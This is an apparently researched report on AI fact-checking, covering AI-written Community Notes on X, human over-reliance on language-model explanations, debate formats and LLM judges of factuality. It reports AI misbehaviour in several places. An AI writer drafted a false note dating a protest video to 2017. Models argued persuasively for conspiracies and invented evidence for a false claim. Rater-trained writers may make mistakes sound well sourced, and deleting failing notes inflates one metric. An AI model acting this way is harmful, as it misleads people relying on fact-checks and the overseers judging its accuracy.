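Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe an AI note writer that they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The program first collects a post's text, date and any photo, along with any post it quotes or answers. Grok 4 Fast, a language model, then searches the web and X for evidence. It is instructed to find sources from across the political spectrum, because the note will need approval from raters on both sides. It also looks at the author and the replies, which may show that the post is a joke.

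A second language model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether to write a note. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. If the search had found a council notice saying that 3 of 20 libraries were closed for repairs, GPT-5 mini would draft a short note linking to the notice. Other programs would check the note's link, length and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it.

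Separating the search from the drafting lets the researchers see whether a mistake came from a bad source or from misreading a good one. But if a note relied on a three-year-old council notice, the link would work and the tone would be neutral, so the note would pass the final checks and the error would remain unless a rater looked at the date.

### Notes that software revises

On 5 February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to raters. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), only contributors with "top writer" status could request a note at first. Other contributors can reject the draft through their ratings or suggest changes in their own words. The software then determines whether the suggestions justify a new version and which corrections to make.

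De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 note versions published up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. They used language models to classify the suggestions and to judge which ones Grok had adopted. About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of the value judgements. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing independently verifiable, so adopting them all would have been a poor policy.

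The final versions scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, and De and colleagues attribute the gain to human feedback. Some of it may be due to chance. The software replaces poorly rated notes more readily than well-rated ones, and a draft that scored badly because it happened to get harsh raters would probably score better the next time even with the same wording. Resubmitting some drafts unchanged would show how much of the improvement came from the revisions.

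Only 1.8% of these notes earned Helpful status and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8% refers to versions, at most about 3% of the posts received a visible collaborative note. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. X treats each version as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some information from the old ratings to the new version.

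These notes may still be useful despite their low success rate, because 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note. The same rate would be a bigger failure on posts with many competing notes.

### Two comparisons with human notes

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, reports in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The public saw about twice as large a share of these notes as of human notes. Li and Bakker found the opposite when they compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on posts the AI writer had also chosen.

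| | R Street Institute: all notes | Li and Bakker: posts chosen by their writer |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes rated Helpful and shown | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes rated Helpful and shown | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| AI notes rated Not Helpful | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Human notes rated Not Helpful | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The biggest difference between the columns is the success rate of the human notes, which is twice as high in the second. Those notes were on posts that users had flagged and an AI writer had considered worth correcting. The human notes in the first column could be on any post, including ones hardly anyone saw, and 17.6% of them explained why a post was not misleading, an option AI writers don't have. The two studies cover different months and different AI writers, but the doubling suggests that much of the AI advantage in the R Street report comes from the choice of posts.

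The choice of posts also affects the second column. People had written notes on only 814 of the 1,597 posts, so the 13.1% includes AI notes on hundreds of posts that had no human-written note, probably because fewer people had seen them.

The AI notes were also at a disadvantage in timing. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66.0% of their notes before the AI note appeared. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. Li and Bakker point to the scoring formula's penalty on notes with few ratings. But with 22 ratings, that penalty would lower a score by less than 1%, and the two groups had almost the same average score (0.25 for AI notes and 0.24 for human notes). A more likely cause is that more of the AI notes may have fallen short of the ten ratings a note effectively needs before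 X will show it.

To make a fairer comparison, the researchers kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, then ran the scoring algorithm again. The AI notes now scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. But this restriction left only about eight ratings per note, and the algorithm would have published 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human ones, which is not a significant difference. Using the same raters also doesn't remove every effect of timing. Somebody who had already learned from a human note that the libraries were only closed for repairs might find the AI note more convincing, or redundant.

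The AI notes' advantage is also small for any one reader. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71.0% of cases. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Li and Bakker say that AI notes did better with raters across the political spectrum. On the formula's rating scale from 0 to 1, they used a model to estimate the advantage at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A note needs support from both sides, so higher ratings from one side may not get many more notes published.

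### Counting only notes that reached a verdict

R Street Institute argues that the share of notes shown understates their quality because it counts unrated notes as failures. Its report therefore uses a "verdict success rate", the number of Helpful notes divided by the number that ended up either Helpful or Not Helpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 of 51,248).

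This measure leaves out 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes. Some had too few ratings. Others had plenty, but X's filter for polarised notes stopped them because most of their support came from one political side. X gives both kinds the status "Needs More Ratings", although raters have in effect already judged the second kind and disagreed.

For AI notes, the size of the second group can be estimated. About 22,500 of them (71.5%) had the status "Needs More Ratings". The report classifies 7,040 of these as short of ratings, which implies that the filter had stopped the other 15,500 or so. If those count as failures, the success rate of AI notes falls from 88.8% to about 26%. The same correction would lower the human rate too, so AI notes might still have the higher rate. But the 88.8% figure could easily mislead readers into thinking that raters approve nearly every AI note they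 examine properly.

The report also uses the measure to predict that X would publish 6,193 of the 7,040 notes if all of them received enough ratings, and it describes this estimate as conservative. If the filter stopped these notes as often as it stopped the others, X would publish only about 1,800.

A writer can also raise its verdict success rate by deleting notes that are about to fail, because a note deleted before it is rated Not Helpful is left out of the rate. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, and X still counts deleted notes against the writer's quota.

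### The Boston protest video

In October 2025, a clip from the American news channel MSNBC showed large crowds in Boston at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. An AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that the video was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the BBC and NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, established that the video was from the October protest.

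Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread to people who could not. Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on it, and other people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer later acknowledged the mistake in a new note with a screenshot of the old one, but many people who saw the earlier screenshots presumably never saw the correction.

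The rating system worked as designed and kept a false note from appearing under the video, but it could not control what contributors did with the draft. Drafts by human writers could leak in the same way, but AI writers produce far more of them. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes by Zesty Walnut Grackle between 1 September and mid-November. Raters had found 174 of them helpful. X could print "unrated draft" across every proposed note to make screenshots harder to misuse, although somebody could still crop out the label.

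Raters stopped other mistakes. One AI note said that an incident in September 2025 had taken place after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen. Almost any rater would notice an error about who was president. The date of a crowd video is much harder to judge, because a rater has to find the original footage or recognise something in the picture.

### What raters reward

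Raters may find a note helpful even if it is inaccurate, so their reasons for preferring AI notes matter. Li and Bakker compared the reasons raters gave on posts that had both AI and human notes. In favourable or partly favourable ratings, raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% compared with 51.2%). In unfavourable or partly unfavourable ratings, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% compared with 22.3%), but called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes). Because AI notes received fewer unfavourable ratings overall, these similar percentages do not mean that they contained as many errors as human notes. The results do suggest that raters preferred AI notes more for their tone and sourcing than for their factual accuracy.

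It makes sense to reward good sourcing. The AI notes linked to Reuters and the BBC more often, while the human notes relied heavily on other posts on X, and an independent rating service scored the AI writer's sources higher for factual reporting. But a note can cite a reliable newspaper for something the newspaper did not report. A rater who sees a calmly worded note with links to respectable sources may not open them, which would be a form of automation bias.

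AI writers are also trained and selected to produce notes that raters like. X trained one of the two language models behind the Community Writer on notes that people had found helpful. ClaimOpinion then chooses among several drafts, and another model predicts whether raters will approve the chosen draft. Raters tend to reject obvious mistakes, so a writer trained this way will learn to avoid them, but it may also learn to make its remaining mistakes sound neutral and well sourced. One filter, though, addresses accuracy directly by comparing a post's pictures with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a photo is old, the cited page has to contain the same photo.

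These programs make most of the decisions before any rater is involved. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. A program that predicts which posts will get a successful note passed 116,649 of them, and the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787. Its filters passed notes on 8,981 posts to raters, who approved notes on 946. Many of the discarded drafts were probably bad or unnecessary, but raters never see them, so they cannot approve an accurate note that the software wrongly predicted they would dislike.

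A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Matthew Allen and colleagues, cited by X's Community Notes team, found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This is some direct evidence that notes are accurate, but the study covered a single topic with many authoritative sources and came out before X allowed AI to write notes. Fact-checkers could test the present system by checking a random sample of visible notes without knowing whether a person or a program wrote each one.

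### Rater attention

Software now writes more than half of the notes that the public sees. Indicator's *Grok is this true* put the AI share at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. A later Indicator analysis found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%. X began the programme on the principle that users, not the platform, should control which notes appear. Formally they still do, but X's own software now writes most of the notes they approve.

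X's Community Notes team presents AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of notes that become visible each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and in June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human proposal. The team takes this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have lost interest in writing because the Community Writer so often proposed a note before they could.

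Ratings have not kept pace with the number of notes, but AI notes use them more efficiently than human notes do. R Street Institute calculates that contributors gave 304 ratings for every AI note that became visible and 908 for every human one. In June, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of visible notes.

But this efficiency also means less scrutiny. In the R Street data, the average AI note received about 55 ratings and the average human note about 81. With fewer raters, it is less likely that one of them knows the street shown in a video or opens a note's second link.

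Unnecessary notes waste some of the raters' time. Raters who marked an AI note Not Helpful said in 50.6% of cases that the post did not need one, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Likewise, a parent's joke that every library in the city must have closed, because her son said so when his homework was due, might receive a note about opening hours. R Street Institute estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary. It recommends filtering out posts that don't need notes before drafting, and reports that one developer's AI note writer improved after he gave it a stronger satire filter.

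The report also recommends AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than human ones and help decide which notes people see first. This could put good notes in front of raters sooner. It would also weaken the main safeguard, because AI raters trained on past human ratings would probably miss the same errors as AI writers trained on those ratings. Some human contributors may already depend on the same software as AI writers. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok. If a rater asks Grok whether a note written by Grok is correct, the answer adds little independent evidence.

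## Language models that explain their verdicts to human checkers

A language model can give its verdict on a claim with reasons or sources and leave the final decision to a person. People who rate AI-written notes work roughly this way, as does anyone who asks a chatbot whether a news story is true. The reasons should make mistakes easier to catch. Someone who reads "false, because the city has closed only 3 of its 20 libraries" can look up the number, whereas an officer who used VeriPol saw only a percentage.

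To evaluate this design, researchers need to measure how often the model is right, how often the person is right after reading its answer, and whether the person can tell when the model is wrong. Good results on one measure can hide bad results on another. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 claims correctly and a checker accepts every verdict. The checker is then also right 90% of the time, but has caught none of the model's ten mistakes. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong output over-reliance, and it corresponds to the commission errors of automation bias.

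### Claims checked with ChatGPT's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 80 crowdworkers and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each person received 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with a paragraph of reasons based on those passages, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

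ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. People who read its explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who read the passages (73%) and well above those who saw only the claims (59%). People who read the explanations were also faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for those who read the passages. But the results differ greatly depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

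| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

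The human checkers' final accuracy was also slightly below ChatGPT's. They rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones, but it gave about three and a half times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. As a result, only about 43% of the verdicts they rejected were wrong, and they would have improved on the model only if more than half had been.

When people did catch a mistake, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim, written in flowery language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

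People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the passages alone. But the experiment had only 16 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Fact-checks of political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested GPT-3.5 on political news. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favourable to each party. One group said which headlines they believed, and the other said which they would share. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw GPT-3.5's check under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw checks written by people.

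| | ChatGPT judged true | ChatGPT unsure | ChatGPT judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but it also called 20% of the true ones false and confirmed only three of them.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. The human checks raised it by 18.1 points. They also raised discernment in sharing by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's checks made almost no difference.

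DeVerna and colleagues also split the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. They found no significant drop in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT identified correctly. The evidence for the increase after "unsure" verdicts is weak, because it rests on only two headlines and they had not planned the analysis in advance.

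The human checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. ChatGPT rarely confirmed a true headline, which probably explains much of the difference between human and AI checks. A newer model that can search the news would probably be unsure less often. The comparison doesn't show whether readers trust human checkers more, because the researchers told participants when a check came from ChatGPT but not when a person had written it.

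Study participants who chose to open ChatGPT's fact checks were more likely to believe false headlines, including ones it had correctly called false. About half of the participants opened nearly all the checks and the rest opened few, so those who opened them may have been more trusting to begin with rather than misled by the checks.

### Over-reliance with newer models

Later experiments have confirmed that explanations save time but also lead to over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

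The paper's text gives accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, which is enough to calculate the share of wrong answers each group caught. If 30% of answers are wrong and people reject a share *d* of those, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6*d* − 0.3. For people who read explanations, this is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so they caught about 41% of the wrong answers.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
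|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a test that measured only overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. People who read explanations were also as confident in their judgements as people who did not. The explanations did the most harm on complex answers, such as a list of threats to a species, and made little difference on simple ones, such as a location.

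However, the experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify each answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong despite this instruction. A model that tried to check the answers impartially would probably have done this more often, and following it would have been less harmful. The 41% is therefore better evidence about one-sided justifications than about explanations in general.

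More capable models can also argue convincingly for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several frontier models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, but people's impressions of the model during the conversation were a poor guide to whether it was telling the truth.

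Relying on AI is less worrying when it is usually right. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people as they checked articles based on data. Thirteen of them let an AI checker make the first assessment and kept the final decision for themselves. On claims that the data supported, the tool agreed with the researchers in 44 of 45 verdicts, and the participants agreed with them in 42 of 45. Participants often trusted the tool's written conclusions even when its charts were broken.

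These results may not apply to professional fact-checkers. Most of the experiments recruited members of the public online, who had little reason to care whether claims about topics such as Neptune or grouse were true. Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals who curate data might be less inclined to accept a model's explanations, but leave this for future research. Professionals know their subject and have a reputation to protect, but they may have far more verdicts to review than the 8 to 40 in a typical experiment.

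### Right verdicts and sound reasons

A human checker may find that a model's reasons do not support its verdict, even if the verdict is right. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 health claims to examine how often this happens. Each claim cited a real scientific study that did not support it, and an expert review had explained why.

Three models judged the claims after reading the full study. When a model called a claim incorrect, the researchers split its explanation into separate arguments, each identifying one fallacy. They accepted an argument if it matched the expert's, or if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and enough to show the claim was wrong.

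| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims called incorrect, with the full study | 75% | 45% | 73% |
| Claims called incorrect, without the study | 85% | 77% | 82% |
| Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's | 32% | 8% | 15% |
| Arguments accepted | 82% | 87% | 80% |

Between 13% and 20% of the arguments for a correct verdict failed the test. Claude had the highest share of acceptable arguments but not the best verdicts, because it missed more than half of the false claims.

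A model's reasoning can differ from the expert's and still be valid. The expert objected that a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine generalised too hastily from a study. A model made the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant evidence. The researchers accepted this second reason as valid too.

The verdict figures need more caution because all 84 claims were false. A program that called every claim incorrect would have scored 100%. All three models scored higher when they were not given the study, although the instructions also differed. Their training data may have included the expert reviews, or they may have tended to reject this kind of claim. Without some true claims in the test, nobody can tell whether a model recognised the errors or was inclined to answer "incorrect" regardless.

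The acceptance rates may be too high. The same three models scored whether the arguments were relevant and sufficient, and one of the researchers checked whether each argument was grounded in the study, knowing which model had written it.

A poorly reasoned explanation can also lead people to reject a correct verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this accounted for 25% of the cases in which people misjudged a claim that ChatGPT had judged correctly. More often, people had relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One person wrongly believed a claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

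### Showing sources

People catch more mistakes when they see evidence without a verdict. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some answers were true, some contained a subtle error (the gum often blocks the intestines) and some were absurd (it wraps around your organs and makes you tell jokes). One group also saw three Google results for each question, and another ran the searches themselves.

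Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Without search results, the average rating for answers with subtle errors was 3.66. It fell to 3.37 when the researchers supplied the results and to 3.42 when people searched for themselves, with no significant difference between the two. Only people who ran their own search rated true answers higher, at 4.16 compared with 3.98 without results, and they were also more confident in those ratings.

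Search results helped, but people still rated subtle errors as more accurate than not. The conditions were favourable, since about 91% of the search results included a correct answer. But a search for a new rumour may mostly return pages that repeat it.

People benefit from sources only if they look at them. In earlier studies that provided external links, only 10–28% of people clicked them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two evidence documents one click away on the same screen as the model's verdict. Of 208 crowdworkers, 64% opened both documents for every claim. That result is encouraging, but each person had only eight claims to check and up to five minutes for each.

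Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation didn't significantly change these rates, although people with an explanation opened fewer of the documents. When evidence is this easy to reach, explanations may do less harm than they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. But choosing to do more research is easier than deciding that the model is wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether people would have found the right answer.

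*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they include suitable outside information.

None of these experiments directly compared showing the sources before the verdict with showing them after it. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that withholding the verdict helps people catch errors but also makes them reject more right answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in that experiment, readers of the three paragraphs would accept about 10 wrong answers and reject 150 right ones. Readers of the explanation would accept 30 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. A medical database might prefer the paragraphs, while a newsroom that has to recheck every rejected answer might not have time for the extra rejections.

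### Stating uncertainty

Showing checkers when a model is unsure could reduce over-reliance on it. Warren and colleagues tested this by displaying a certainty score with every verdict. One group also read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as conflicting evidence, while another read an ordinary explanation of the verdict.

People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, so they responded to the certainty score. But the researchers had chosen claims on which the model was right equally often at both levels, so the score could not help anyone find the model's mistakes. In practice, a score is useful only if the model is wrong more often when its certainty is low. Compared with ordinary explanations, explanations of uncertainty didn't significantly reduce the use of wrong verdicts, and they confused some people.

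Readers also need to know which kinds of claims a model tends to give uncertain answers about. In the headline experiment, 13 of the 15 headlines that received uncertain answers from ChatGPT were true, but participants had no way of knowing this. ChatGPT may have added to the problem by often beginning these answers with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support.

### Giving both sides

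If people find it hard to doubt a single explanation, a model could also argue the opposite case. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the verdict was right. Overall, people were no more accurate than when they read Wikipedia passages.

A model asked to defend a false claim may invent evidence for it. One experiment included the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he ranked third when arguing for it. A reader with no other information could only guess which was right.

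Longer exchanges have produced better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. They judged claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. Two copies of the model argued opposite sides in some sessions, while in others a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time.

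Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser was almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. The advantage of debate over the single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views, but not statistically significant among sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve after a discussion with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started below chance, so even random guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to be confident that the final accuracies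 really differed.

Both experiments compared debate with an adviser that was no more reliable than a coin toss. A useful fact-checking model would be right much more often. From the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing from a right adviser and 37% after hearing from a wrong one. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, people's accuracy is therefore

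0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*).

People with a one-sided adviser would match the 70% accuracy reached with debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79%, assuming they responded to its arguments in the same way. Two-sided arguments therefore seem most useful when the model is unreliable on a claim or somebody might have instructed it to mislead. When the model is nearly always right, they give people a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

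### Asking for the person's judgement first

Another remedy is to make people commit to a verdict before they see the model's. Rahman and colleagues did this in every session, but it didn't prevent over-reliance on the single adviser. Accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong. People moved towards the adviser's verdict by almost the same amount in both cases, so they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

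The experiment had no group that skipped the first judgement. Such a group might have followed the adviser even more, since *Golden Balls* viewers relied less on a flag when they saw it after watching the clip. However, *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites earlier studies in which making people think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance without making them better at choosing when to follow advice.

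Recording a first verdict also shows what the model's advice changed. In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. About half of these participants gave up the right answer. A newsroom that stored only final verdicts would see the mistakes but not know that its checkers had been right before they read the model's explanation.

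## Automated grading of language models' factual accuracy, with human audits

AI developers test new models on thousands of questions, and people cannot read every answer. Developers therefore often use another language model, called a language model judge, to grade the answers. People check some of the grades, or label a small set of answers to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Splitting an answer into claims

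A long answer can mix true and false statements, so many automated judges grade it claim by claim. The judge splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then looks for evidence in a given document or on the web, and labels each claim according to a rubric, a written set of grading instructions. A formula combines the labels into a score, often the share of claims that the evidence supports.

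Suppose someone asks a model about a city's libraries, and the judge's only evidence is a council notice from the spring. According to the notice, three of the city's 20 libraries closed on 3 March for roof repairs, and the council has budgeted £2.1 million for the work and expects all three to reopen in September. The model answers: "Three of the city's 20 libraries closed in March for roof repairs. The repairs cost about £2 million. All three reopened in September, and visits have risen since."

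The notice supports all three claims in the first sentence (that the city has 20 libraries, that three closed in March, and that they closed for roof repairs). The second sentence is harder to grade. A grader using a lenient rubric would accept it because £2.1 million is about £2 million, but one using a strict rubric would reject it because a budget is not a final cost. The notice supports neither of the two claims in the third sentence, since it only forecasts the reopening and doesn't mention visits.

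| How the judge splits the answer | Strict rubric | Lenient rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Four claims, with the first sentence left whole | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Six claims | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The same answer can therefore score from 25% to 67% on the same evidence. If the judge could also search the web and found a newspaper report that the libraries had reopened in September, the score could reach 5 of 6 (83%). Scores from two judges are comparable only if both split answers the same way, use the same rubric and have access to the same evidence.

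Splitting can also hide errors in how facts are connected. If the model had written that the council was repairing the roofs because the libraries had closed, a judge might extract "the council is repairing the roofs" and "the libraries closed". Both claims are true, but the answer reverses cause and effect.

### SAFE and the comparison with crowdworkers

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an early automated system for grading language models' factual accuracy. SAFE used a language model to split answers into claims and check them with Google searches.

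Scoring answers by their share of supported claims favors short answers. The first sentence about the libraries, for example, would score 100% alone. Wei and colleagues therefore combined this share, *P*, with *R*, the number of supported claims divided by the number a reader would want, *K*, and capped at 1. The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If *K* is 8, the full library answer scores 0.57 under the lenient rubric with six claims, and its first sentence alone scores 0.55.

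SAFE gave the same label as crowdworkers to 72% of about 16,000 claims from AI-written biographies. The researchers judged a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, and sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowdworkers in 19. They concluded that language models can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

However, the crowdworkers had labelled the claims for an earlier study in which they had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the web. Suppose a biography says that a chemist once coached a school chess team, and only a local newspaper mentions it. A crowdworker who finds nothing on Wikipedia would be following the instructions by choosing "not supported". But if SAFE and the researcher both found the newspaper, the comparison would count SAFE as right and the crowdworker as wrong.

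The 76% therefore reflects SAFE's better access to evidence as well as any better judgement. A fairer test would give people the same search tool and have adjudicators who did not help build SAFE settle the disagreements. They would also check some of the claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed. If all the labels they agreed on were right, SAFE would be correct on about 93% of claims and the crowdworkers on 77%, but any shared mistakes would lower both figures.

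### Judges that name the error

Newer systems give people more to check than a label. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models trained to go through an answer sentence by sentence, quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. One error type is a forecast restated as a fact, such as the claim that the libraries reopened in September when the source only predicted that they would. A person could check that label by comparing the claim with the quoted sentence from the source.

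The training data contained 15,660 examples, most with errors that language models had planted. On 519 manually checked test items, the better of the two trained models averaged 92.3% accuracy across error types, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o, the best of the general models. The general models were especially poor at recognising reversed causes or sequences. None identified more than 27% of these errors, while the better of the two trained models identified 89%.

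But the test items came from the same process as the training data. On FRANK, an older set of human-labelled errors, the trained model's lead over GPT-5 nearly disappeared (77.2% compared with 76.5%). On six tests that asked only whether evidence supported a claim, GPT-5 did slightly better. The strongest argument for the small model is probably its cost, since the 519-item test cost $4.40 to run with the small model and $23.90 with GPT-5.

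A rubric can also measure something other than accuracy. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models claims to check, along with fact-checkers' articles, then altered important details in the articles' most relevant sentences. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 80% to 17% accuracy on English claims, but the score a language model judge gave its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25.

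Shah suggests that automated grading underestimates the damage from bad evidence, but the rubric seems a more likely cause than the automated judge. The rubric gave 15 of its 25 points for avoiding political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which altered evidence hardly affects. The other 10 were for logic and use of the evidence supplied, and a model can reason well from false evidence. When Shah scored answers to 15 English claims by hand with the same rubric, the average also fell only modestly, from 17.7 to 13.3.

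### Errors in the human labels

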